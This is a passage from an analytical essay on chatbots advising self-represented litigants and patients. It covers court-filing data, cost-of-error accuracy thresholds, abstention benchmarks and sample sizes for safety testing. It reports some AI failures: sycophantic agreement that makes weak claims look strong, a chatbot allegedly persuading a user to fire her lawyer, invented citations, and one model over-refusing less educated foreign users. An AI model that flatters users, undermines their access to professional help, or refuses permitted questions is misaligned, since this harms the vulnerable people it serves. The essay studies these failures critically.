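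Cohen-Sasson suggests that a chatbot can produce fluent prose full of citations more easily than a convincing account of what happened to the plaintiff, and that the account matters more to a federal judge. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases. Or the chatbot may agree too readily with the user's version of events and make a poor claim look strong. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

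Timing may also explain part of the gap in dismissals. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they tend to be newer, and many of the newest cases are still pending. The newer cases that have already ended probably include a large share of quick dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases limit his results. On the other hand, the flag misses some complaints written with AI and marks some written without it, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

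Shah and Levy avoid much of the timing problem by giving every case the same 180 days to end. They compare all self-represented cases from before and after the arrival of AI, whether or not a chatbot helped.

| Outcome of cases that ended within 180 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
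| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Tashea cites falling losses and rising settlements as a sign that outcomes may be improving, but leaves out the rise in dismissals. Dismissals and losses together still fell slightly, from about 79% to 76%. But a settlement may be generous or nearly worthless, and the records don't show which. Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of the cases has not detectably changed. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy calls it "sort of unclear" whether people are getting more access to justice in substance.

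### Whether the new litigants are poor

A fee waiver lets people sue without first paying the filing fee, which is $405 in federal court, if they declare that they can't afford it. Fee waivers were involved in 27.3% of complaints flagged for AI use and 24.4% of unflagged complaints. This difference is compatible with anything from about one percentage point fewer waivers among AI users to nearly seven points more. So the data don't show that AI users are poorer, but they don't rule out a modest difference.

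The share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. Cohen-Sasson takes this as evidence that the surge in filings didn't come mainly from poor people. But the number of plaintiffs with waivers may still have grown, because self-represented filings rose, by his count, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. If the waiver rates apply to these filings, the number with waivers rose roughly 31%, from about 1,760 a quarter to about 2,310. Filings without a waiver grew by about 72%.

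Many people can also afford $405 but not a lawyer's fee of several thousand dollars. This comparison would count them as better off, even though they have no professional to check the chatbot's answer. Fee waivers measure poverty, so they miss some people who are vulnerable because they lack a lawyer.

### The case for flawed help

Even poor help may be worth having if the alternative is to do nothing. A defendant who files nothing in a debt or eviction case will often lose by default, without the court considering whether the claim is sound. Tashea writes that a handful of companies bring most predatory debt lawsuits and aim to win them by default. A tenant who files a clumsy response with one bad citation at least makes the landlord prove the case.

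Help from a chatbot seems to work sometimes, as in Lynn White's eviction appeal and the case of a man with muscle breakdown whom ChatGPT reportedly told to go to hospital. But Tashea has argued elsewhere that there is little evidence that legal technology helps people at all.

Even if a chatbot doesn't improve anyone's chance of success, it may increase the number of successes by letting more people try. Shah and Levy count about 390 settlements a quarter in quickly resolved self-represented cases before AI, and more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025. Some of the additional settlements would have happened anyway, but people who would never have sued without a chatbot could not have settled. For them, Cohen-Sasson's dismissal rate of 61.1% should be compared with a failure rate of 100%, instead of the 53.6% among other self-represented plaintiffs.

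Filing can also have value for people who lose. Cohen-Sasson draws on research into procedural justice, which finds that people care about being heard as well as about winning. Someone who files and loses has at least had a judge read the claim. The judge must be able to follow the filing, however, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that AI can make an otherwise incoherent one legible. Liu and colleagues report that a bankruptcy court in North Carolina has recognised that self-represented litigants stand to gain the most from AI's ability to improve access to justice. Arbel (2025) argues that careful use of these tools can help the legal system offer greater access even as caseloads grow quickly.

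Defenders of chatbots can also point out that professionals make mistakes, including the lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings. A fair test therefore compares the chatbot with the lawyer or doctor the user could get, who may be overworked or unfamiliar with the problem.

### How bad advice can be worse than none

All of this assumes that the user would otherwise have no help. If the chatbot replaces better help, the user may end up worse off, like the litigant whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded to fire her lawyer. More often, a tenant who has a finished letter from a chatbot may not call legal aid, and chatbots tend to become less likely to suggest it as a conversation goes on.

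In a trial that predates AI chatbots, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. Nearly all of them got help filling in forms, and a randomly chosen group was also offered a legal-aid lawyer. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Help with forms is close to what a chatbot provides, so a tenant who settles for a chatbot when she could have had a lawyer may halve her chance of staying. The trial had no group without any help, so it can't show whether help with forms was better than nothing.

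Lawyers don't always make such a difference. In an earlier trial by Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), people appealing over unemployment benefits were not significantly more likely to win if law students had offered to represent them. When human help would barely improve someone's chances, they lose little by using a chatbot instead.

Zhang and colleagues' model gives a way to work out who gains and who loses. A person with a claim worth *v* picks the option with the highest expected value:

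- Hire a lawyer: chance of winning with a lawyer × *v* − lawyer's fee
- Go to court alone: chance of winning alone × *v* − cost of drafting
- Do nothing: 0

In the model, AI reduces only the cost of drafting. Suppose the chance of winning is 60% with a lawyer and 20% without one, the lawyer charges $6,000, and drafting the papers without one takes $1,000 worth of effort. AI cuts that to $200. The last column adds a case outside the model, in which a chatbot convinces the user that the chance of winning without a lawyer is 50%.

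| Value of claim | Choice before AI | Choice with AI | Choice if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Go alone |
| $3,000 | Do nothing | Go alone | Go alone |
| $14,000 | Hire a lawyer | Go alone | Go alone |
| $40,000 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer | Go alone |

Cheaper drafting benefits the person with the $3,000 claim, who couldn't sensibly pay a lawyer. It also helps the person with the $14,000 claim a little, because the saving slightly outweighs the lower chance of winning. Overconfidence is much more expensive. The person with the $40,000 claim could expect $18,000 after fees with a lawyer but only $7,800 alone. Believing the chatbot therefore loses them $10,200, while the person with the $500 claim loses only $100.

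In this example, the person who loses most is therefore someone who gave up other help. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this is happening on a large scale, since household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. But total spending could stay high even if some people dropped a lawyer when they shouldn't have.

The model also leaves out what a losing plaintiff may have to pay. The school district in Brownfield's case asked for $7,000 in legal costs, which would exceed any gain from a $3,000 claim. A plaintiff may also wait until it is too late for a lawyer to take the case. People with no savings and no lawyer would struggle to absorb such losses, even if they gave up nothing by using the chatbot.

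In medicine, someone without a doctor can usually search the web, ask a pharmacist or go to an emergency department. In the Oxford trial, the control group used their ordinary sources and chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users. So a chatbot that delays an emergency visit by a day can leave even a patient without a regular doctor worse off than no chatbot would.

The opponents of self-represented people have chatbots too. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the filings, orders and other events that a court records in each case. The average number in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in self-represented cases, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides have lawyers. If landlords and debt collectors can also file more documents, a self-represented person may need a chatbot just to keep up.

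### The comparison that would settle it

For a whole group of users, whether a flawed chatbot helps depends largely on how many of them would otherwise have had better help. The chatbot does as much good as harm when the share of its users who give up a lawyer for it is:

Break-even share = (losses with no help − losses with the chatbot) ÷ (losses with no help − losses with a lawyer)

In the invented eviction example from the start, thirty of a hundred tenants would lose their homes with no help, ten with the chatbot and two with a legal-aid lawyer. The chatbot therefore saves homes overall unless more than (30 − 10) ÷ (30 − 2), or about 71%, of its users would otherwise have had the lawyer. If twenty-five tenants lost their homes with a worse chatbot, that threshold would fall to 5 ÷ 28, or about 18%. If more than thirty did, the chatbot would increase the number of lost homes whatever the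 share.

Neither of the two federal court studies provides these numbers. Both cover only people who sued or were sued, so they miss people who gave up, settled early or found a lawyer after a chatbot told them to. They are also limited to federal courts, where the growth is among plaintiffs. Most eviction and debt cases are in state courts, and the vulnerable person in those cases is usually the defendant.

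A randomised trial could test whether a flawed chatbot is better than none. Legal aid offices turn many tenants away because they have too few lawyers. Researchers could give some of these tenants the usual leaflet, some a general chatbot, and some a tool built with the court. The Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, is developing such a tool with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Frank's *A Summer of Site Visits* (2026) explains that users can click through the steps or ask an AI assistant that draws on content from the court. The assistant could still be wrong, but it should be less likely to give a tenant in Ohio a deadline from Arizona.

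The trial would have to follow every tenant, including those who never filed anything, and record who still had a home six months later, who lost by default and how much each person paid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in lost homes from 30% to 25%, it would need about 1,250 tenants in each group. Researchers couldn't stop tenants given the leaflet from using ChatGPT on their own, so they would need to ask what everyone used, and the measured difference between the groups would be smaller than the chatbot's real effect.

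That trial would cover only people without a lawyer. To measure displacement, a second trial would offer a chatbot to a random half of the tenants who qualify for a free lawyer, and count how many in each half meet with a lawyer. A health trial could work the same way with people who have no regular doctor. It would record how soon those with urgent symptoms reached care, and what happened to them afterwards.

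## Setting an accuracy target by the cost of error

Developers must decide before such trials are finished which questions a chatbot should answer and which it should pass on to a lawyer, a doctor or an emergency line. The usual accuracy figure is a poor guide to that decision. Kalai and colleagues gave two of OpenAI's smaller models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a certain politician was vice president.

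| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the other model, but it also gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a declined question earns nothing, o4-mini has the higher total only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.08 points. For a tenant facing eviction, the harm from a wrong deadline is far more than a twelfth of the benefit from a right one.

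An average score also doesn't show which questions the model gets wrong. ChatGPT-5.5, for instance, did much worse on breathing emergencies than on routine questions, and a developer could raise its overall score by improving only the routine answers.

### When an answer is worth giving

A *risk-weighted accuracy target* is a required level of accuracy that rises with the harm a wrong answer would do. Three values determine it. A right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining with a referral to other help is worth *a*. The zero point for all three is what would happen if the user got nothing from the chatbot, not even a referral. An answer with a probability *p* of being right is then worth, on average:

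p × b − (1 − p) × c

The model should answer when this is more than *a*, which is the case when:

p > (a + c) / (b + c)

The chance of error is 1 − *p*, and *c* is the chance that the error goes unnoticed, multiplied by the chance that the user acts on it and by the resulting loss. The values below are invented, with *b* set to 1.

| Situation | *a* | *c* | Threshold for *p* | Highest acceptable chance of error |
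|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction question, lawyer available | 0.5 | 4 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Eviction question, no lawyer | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Medical emergency, ambulance available | 0.8 | 9 | 0.98 | 2% |

The last column equals (b − a) / (b + c). The numerator is how much more a right answer helps than a referral, and the denominator is the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. In the emergency, calling an ambulance gives the patient most of the benefit of a perfect answer, so a right answer adds only 0.2, while the gap between a right answer and a wrong one is 10.

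The threshold applies to each answer separately, so a model can reach it on average and still give answers that it should have withheld. Suppose people with a lawyer available ask a chatbot 100 questions about eviction. The chatbot has a 99% chance of being right on each of the first 50 and an 81% chance on each of the rest, so its average is 90%. Answering everything is worth 50 points in total, the same as declining everything. Answering the first 50 and referring the rest to the lawyer is worth 72.5. To do this, the model has to identify which questions it is likely to get wrong. Researchers call the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy *calibration*.

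### Why vulnerability can move the target either way

The value of *c* depends on how well the user can check an answer. Suppose an uncaught error loses five points, a careful checker misses 10% of errors and a poor checker misses 90%, and both act on the errors they miss. Then *c* is 0.5 for the careful checker and 4.5 for the poor one. If there is nobody to refer them to, the threshold is 0.33 for the careful checker and 0.82 for the poor one. An answer that is 60% likely to be right is therefore useful to a retired judge who will read the case before citing it, but dangerous to a tenant who will cite the case without reading it.

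A crisis also raises *c*, because the user has less time to notice the error and may lose something irreplaceable. This raises the threshold, but the lack of a professional lowers *a*, which lowers it. Suppose a client has a lawyer (*a* = 0.5, *c* = 2), while a tenant has none and an error would do her twice as much harm (*a* = 0, *c* = 4). The client's threshold is 0.83 and the tenant's is 0.80, so the chatbot should answer the tenant slightly more readily, even though she is more vulnerable on both counts. Her threshold would be higher than the client's only if an error did her more than 2.5 times as much harm.

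This does not justify giving her a worse model. She still loses more than the client from each error and would gain more from any improvement in accuracy. The threshold only determines what to do with an answer of a given quality, and refusing to answer protects her poorly. Her *c* may even be smaller than it looks, since someone who would otherwise lose by default has less to lose from bad advice.

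Emergencies are different because an ambulance will usually come even for a patient who has no doctor, so *a* stays high for people with no other help. Extra caution with vulnerable users therefore makes sense when they report chest pain, but may be a mistake when they ask how to answer an eviction claim.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give a model no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for an error. In the formula, *a* and *c* are then both zero, so the threshold is also zero and any guess is better than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit but could still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

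They proposed that every test question state a confidence target *t*. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the formula above with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = t / (1 − t):

(a + c) / (b + c) = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [1 / (1 − t)] = t

Accuracy targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% target.) Some human exams work similarly, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

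A tester can also convert a threshold into a penalty. The threshold of 0.90 for people with a lawyer corresponds to a penalty of 9, although *c* was only 4. Compared with the referral they give up, these people gain 0.5 from a right answer and lose 4.5 from a wrong one, which is 9 times as much. For the emergency, the penalty is 49. A tester can therefore put any combination of the three values into Kalai and colleagues' format.

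In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would change what developers adopt. They used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA, where 1 is perfect.

| | No stated penalty | With safeguard | Stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
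| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered every model's plain accuracy, shown in the first two columns, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When the scoring includes a stated penalty, the safeguard improves every model's score.

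Some newer benchmarks penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law and health. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. The best score at its launch was 4.8. On a later leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%.

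The gap between Fable's two figures implies that it got about 24% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 4, the value for a tenant without a lawyer, the same answers would score 67 − 4 × 24 = −29, which is worse than declining every question. This calculation may understate the model's score, because it might have declined more often if its instructions had mentioned that penalty. The questions also come from academic and industry sources, and tenants may ask easier ones.

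Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a stricter rule for legal work. In a set of 120 tasks for AI agents, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement. But it scores no lower than a blank page, so an agent with nothing else to submit can guess without lowering its score.

### Whether models can keep to a threshold

A stated target is useful only if the model follows it. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

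*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, responded even less to the stated penalty for a wrong answer. The study varied that penalty from 0.1 to 100, which should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost every question.

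The researchers also asked the models how confident they were and applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the stated confidence was high enough. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models, but every average stayed below zero, the score for declining every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. Their figures suggest that on these questions the estimates were also inaccurate, since a well-calibrated model with the right threshold would not average below zero. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a typical gap of 84 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

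A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model follows the threshold either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, even though the threshold was stricter.

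Other wordings of the 75% rule produced refusal rates between 9% and 35%. A sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold produced a rate of 55%. The models did little better when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold.

The wording of the instruction also mattered in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where a model could decline a question and ask a better-informed model for help, much as a chatbot might refer a user to a lawyer. The instruction used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

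Training can teach a model to decline to answer, but perhaps not reliably. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 at thresholds of 50% and 90% and then tested it at 75%, where it answered only 1% of the questions. When the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A user in a hurry could easily type a similar instruction and unknowingly remove the model's caution.

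Some questions have no right answer as asked, however much the model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models detect an unsolvable problem even when they go on to answer it. People without lawyers are especially likely to ask such questions. For instance, they may ask about an eviction deadline without naming the state, or assume a rule that doesn't exist.

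### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't be trusted to follow a threshold, a developer can have separate software apply it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) also recommends splitting the decision into separate skills. In Moon's version, the model answers and is then asked in a fresh conversation whether that answer is correct. The software converts the second response into a probability, using a set of questions on which another language model has already graded the first model's answers. It releases the original answer only if the probability is above the threshold.

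This worked as intended when the graded questions resembled the test questions. The models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon took the graded questions from TriviaQA, a general quiz, and applied the result to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by declining every question.

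Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge which of the original model's answers to release. On TriviaQA, the copy released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and the share of wrong answers among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the copy again scored below a system that always declines to answer.

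So a developer shouldn't calibrate a legal chatbot on general knowledge and expect the threshold to hold for eviction claims. The developer would need graded answers about deadlines, forms and local courts, which none of the legal benchmarks described earlier provides. The number may be manageable. In one of Moon's tests, the external threshold did worse with 100 graded questions than always declining, and slightly better with 200, though a developer might need that many for each type of legal question.

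Results from models of up to 32 billion parameters may not hold for the best current ones, and Wang et al. and Kalai et al. tested models that are now about a year old. Newer models could be better at following an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure", but until someone shows that they are, a developer has no good reason to rely on one.

### Unequal errors in trauma care and medical devices

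Hospitals have long set different limits for different errors. In trauma care, under-triage usually means a severely injured patient doesn't get the trauma team, and over-triage means the team responds to someone who isn't severely injured (*Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway*). The American College of Surgeons accepts at most 5% under-triage but up to 35% over-triage (*Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*). The Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10% under-triage.

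These limits are matters of judgement. The college accepted over-triage of up to 50% until 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* still gives that figure. The limits are also hard to meet. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9%. The Taipei study states that no trauma system keeps under-triage within the limits without too much over-triage.

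In the *TraumaNetwork* study, a Swiss trauma centre could have avoided 257 needless alarms by dropping one alarm rule for car and truck passengers, but it would have missed eight more severely injured patients. A hospital that keeps the rule is in effect treating one missed patient as at least as bad as about 32 needless alarms. At that ratio, it should call the team whenever the chance of a severe injury is above 1 in 33. A decision *not* to call the team should therefore be at least 97% likely to be right, which is close to the 0.98 in the emergency example.

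The comparison has a limit, because a needless trauma alarm mainly takes up hospital staff time and the patient still gets treated. When a chatbot needlessly declines a question, the user goes without an answer. A tolerance of 35% for needless alarms therefore doesn't justify refusing 35% of the tenants who could have had a good answer. A hospital could also meet its overall limit for under-triage and still fail older patients. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* cites several studies that found more under-triage in this group.

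Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, manufacturers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and decide in advance which combinations to accept. Many use a five-step scale of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has proposed four categories for medical software, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output guides treatment. Software that diagnoses a critical condition belongs in the highest category.

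A chatbot developer could group questions in a similar way instead of setting a separate error penalty for each one. The lowest class might cover errors that waste an afternoon, the middle class those that lose the user money they can replace, and the top class those that can make someone lose a home, custody of a child or their life. With penalties of 1, 4 and 19 and no referral available, the thresholds would be 50%, 80% and 95%.

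### Who sets the costs

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold makes a test fair as long as the instructions state it. That is enough for comparing models, but a developer whose chatbot answers questions about eviction can't avoid choosing a threshold, because letting the chatbot answer everything sets the threshold at zero.

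If one expert puts the cost of a wrong deadline at 4 and another puts it at 8, the acceptable chance of error for a tenant without a lawyer is 20% under the first estimate and 11% under the second. The value of a referral, *a*, matters about as much. With the cost at 4, raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 cuts the acceptable chance of error from 20% to 10%.

Developers have a stake in these values. A user who acts on a wrong answer may sue, as the Florida man with the embolism did. A tenant who got a refusal and then lost by default probably won't, and may not connect the loss to the refusal. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages developers to refuse too much, although competition for users has the opposite effect. In trauma care, a professional body sets and publishes the limits, and hospitals measure themselves against them. Legal aid offices, tenants' groups and courts could set and publish limits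 for housing questions.

They could also replace some of the guesswork with data. If a legal aid office found that one in five tenants referred by chatbots gets a lawyer, and if the lawyer's help is worth as much as a right answer, *a* would be about 0.2. With *c* = 4, the threshold would be 0.84.

### Knowing who is vulnerable without profiling

A threshold that depends on the user mostly doesn't require the chatbot to find out who is poor, isolated or frightened, because much of the harm from an error depends on the question. Anyone can lose their home after being given the wrong deadline for answering an eviction claim, and a missed stroke can disable anyone. A developer can therefore set a strict threshold for both kinds of question, whoever is asking.

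The question doesn't reveal whether the user has other help, but the chatbot can ask. A legal aid office would also ask, "Do you have a lawyer, and when is your hearing?", and the user can decline to say. Guessing from spelling or vocabulary is worse because it is intrusive and can lead to the wrong response. Claude 3 Opus, as mentioned earlier, refused less educated foreign users unusually often. A system that became stricter with anyone who wrote like a self-represented litigant would refuse the people least likely to have other help.

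If users don't say whether they have a lawyer, the developer has to pick one threshold for everyone, and some users will be worse off. Suppose an answer about eviction is 85% likely to be right, which falls between the thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 in the first example. Giving that answer is worth 0.25. A tenant without a lawyer loses that 0.25 if the chatbot declines, and a tenant with a lawyer ends up 0.25 worse off than with the referral if it answers. Because the losses are equal, the better policy depends on which kind of tenant asks more often. Most tenants in American eviction courts have no lawyer, so answering would usually be the better policy there.

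### The harm of refusing too often

A model can look very safe by refusing so many questions that it is useless. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so a model that declined every question would score 0%. Moon's results can be used to estimate how much is lost through excessive refusal. At a threshold of 50%, a system that released all the right answers and no others would have gained 0.237 points per question over one that always declines. Models with the "I abstain" line gained 0.025, about a tenth of what was possible, while using the external threshold gained 0.092, or nearly two-fifths.

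A referral is also useful only if the user can get help from it. In the Oxford trial, one chatbot told a British patient to ring Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, which was useless advice. "Consult a lawyer" does little for someone who has already called three offices. A developer who wants a model to decline more often can reduce the harm by improving the referral, for instance by including the phone number and opening hours of the court's self-help desk.

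The formula covers only answering and declining, but a chatbot can also ask for a missing fact, leave out a doubtful detail or say how sure it is. Confidence warnings are the weakest of these options because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, some users ignore them. Advice that protects the user even if the model is wrong is better. If a chatbot can't determine whether a tenant has five days or ten to answer an eviction claim, it can tell her to file within five and to call the clerk today to confirm the date.

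## Testing a system against the target, and who answers for failure

A developer who has set a target still has to show that the chatbot meets it. If the target for eviction questions is no more than one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers, a test of 200 questions can't show that the chatbot meets it, even if every answer is right. A test of 200,000 questions can't show it either if almost all of them come from people who write fluent English.

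### What a test should count

A test needs a separate count of severe errors, because in an overall score many right answers to minor questions outweigh a few wrong ones that could make someone lose their home. Xiao and colleagues' test of breathing questions included such a count. Developers should also decide which errors count as severe before they see the results.

The target should apply to the worst-served group as well as to the average. Suppose one user in ten writes in Spanish, and the chatbot makes severe errors in 1% of its answers to them and in none of its other answers. The average is then one in 1,000, a tenth of the rate for Spanish speakers. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss poor performance for a combination of them, as it would have with Claude 3 Opus and less educated Iranians. Two levels of education and two nationalities make four groups to test, and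 every further characteristic multiplies the number.

Finally, some of the testing has to involve real people, because exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how users fared in the Oxford trial. Testers should record what each person decided to do and, if possible, what happened afterwards.

### Why it takes 3,000 clean answers

If a chatbot makes severe errors at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

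(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a system gives n test answers with no severe errors, the 95% upper bound on its severe error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 answers with no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 such answers, and more if the test turns up any severe errors.

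| Rate to rule out | Tests needed with no severe error | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The developer has to set the number of tests and the number of errors allowed before testing begins. Adding tests after each failure until the result looks acceptable would let too many bad systems pass.

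Each group needs its own 3,000 tests. If 3,000 tests were split evenly among ten groups, a clean record would show only that each group's failure rate is below 1%.

Strict rules can also fail a good chatbot. A chatbot with a true severe-error rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a severe error, but only a 5% chance of doing so in all ten groups. The developer can get the same assurance by running about 9,200 tests per group and allowing up to four severe errors in each. This chatbot would then pass in all ten groups about 97% of the time, but someone would have to grade 92,000 answers.

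The formula assumes the tests are independent, but rewordings of the same question are not independent. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 messages about strokes, meningitis and two other emergencies. If the messages were independent, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases would be 2.3%. But if each description came in 16 versions, as in the main test, there were only eight descriptions. Versions of one description often get the same answer, as happened in the test of the crisis banner. If the versions always agreed, the 128 messages would count as only eight tests, and the upper bound would be 31%.

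Graders miss errors too. If they catch 80% of severe errors and find none in 3,000 answers, the result shows only that the severe error rate is below about one in 800. At five minutes an answer, grading that many would take a lawyer or doctor 250 hours for each group.

Trials with real people are smaller still. The Oxford researchers collected 600 responses per chatbot, so even a perfect result would only have ruled out failure rates above 0.5%. A developer could use a large test of answers to measure how often severe errors occur, and a smaller trial to measure how many of those errors people miss and act on.

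### Why testing has to continue after release

A chatbot that makes one severe error in 10,000 answers would probably make none in a test of 3,000. If people asked it a million questions a month, it would make about 100 severe errors in that time. At that scale, monitoring its answers in use can find failures that no affordable test would.

Another reason to keep checking is that a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for its successor. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave false citations more often than the best GPT-4o release.

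Developers could have experts grade a random sample of real conversations about evictions or chest pain, with extra samples from small groups. The same 3/n rule limits these samples, so developers also need reports from people who see the harm, such as court clerks, legal aid offices and emergency departments. A chat log normally ends before the hearing or the hospital visit, so developers could ask users for permission to contact them later, though those harmed most may be the least likely to reply.

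### Two chatbots for people without lawyers

A chatbot that covers one area of law should be easier to test than a general one, but the published results for such tools are limited. In early 2024, People's Law School, a legal education group in British Columbia, launched Beagle+, a chatbot for everyday legal problems. Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, reports that repeated testing and refinement brought it to 99% accuracy in legal conversations. The article doesn't give the number of conversations, the definition of accuracy or any results by group. A 1% error rate would be ten times the one in 1,000 in the example above, although many of the errors may have been minor.

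Alaska's courts built AVA, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, to answer questions about probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. AVA draws on and cites the courts' self-help pages. The project was supposed to take three months but took more than a year, according to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*. Perlo (2026), in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, attributes the delays to hallucinations and other unexpected results. The courts released AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

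AVA's team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form a user should submit, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Even if AVA had answered all 91 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 3.3%. That might be tolerable for some probate forms but would be too high for a deadline that decides who inherits a house.

User testing also revealed a problem that no accuracy score would have shown. AVA kept telling people it was sorry for their loss, and Futurism reports that they were tired of hearing it. The team removed the condolences.

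### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Automatic citation checking is the most developed remedy. If a checker caught as large a share of errors as GPT-5 did with search tools, the chance that a ten-citation document from GPT-5.1 contains at least one false citation would fall from about 49% to about 10%. But most of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, and a citation checker can't catch a wrong deadline given without a citation.

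Liu and colleagues recommend that companies build such checks into their free chatbots, so that the user never sees the invented case. Cost is an obstacle, because GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps for each short excerpt, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

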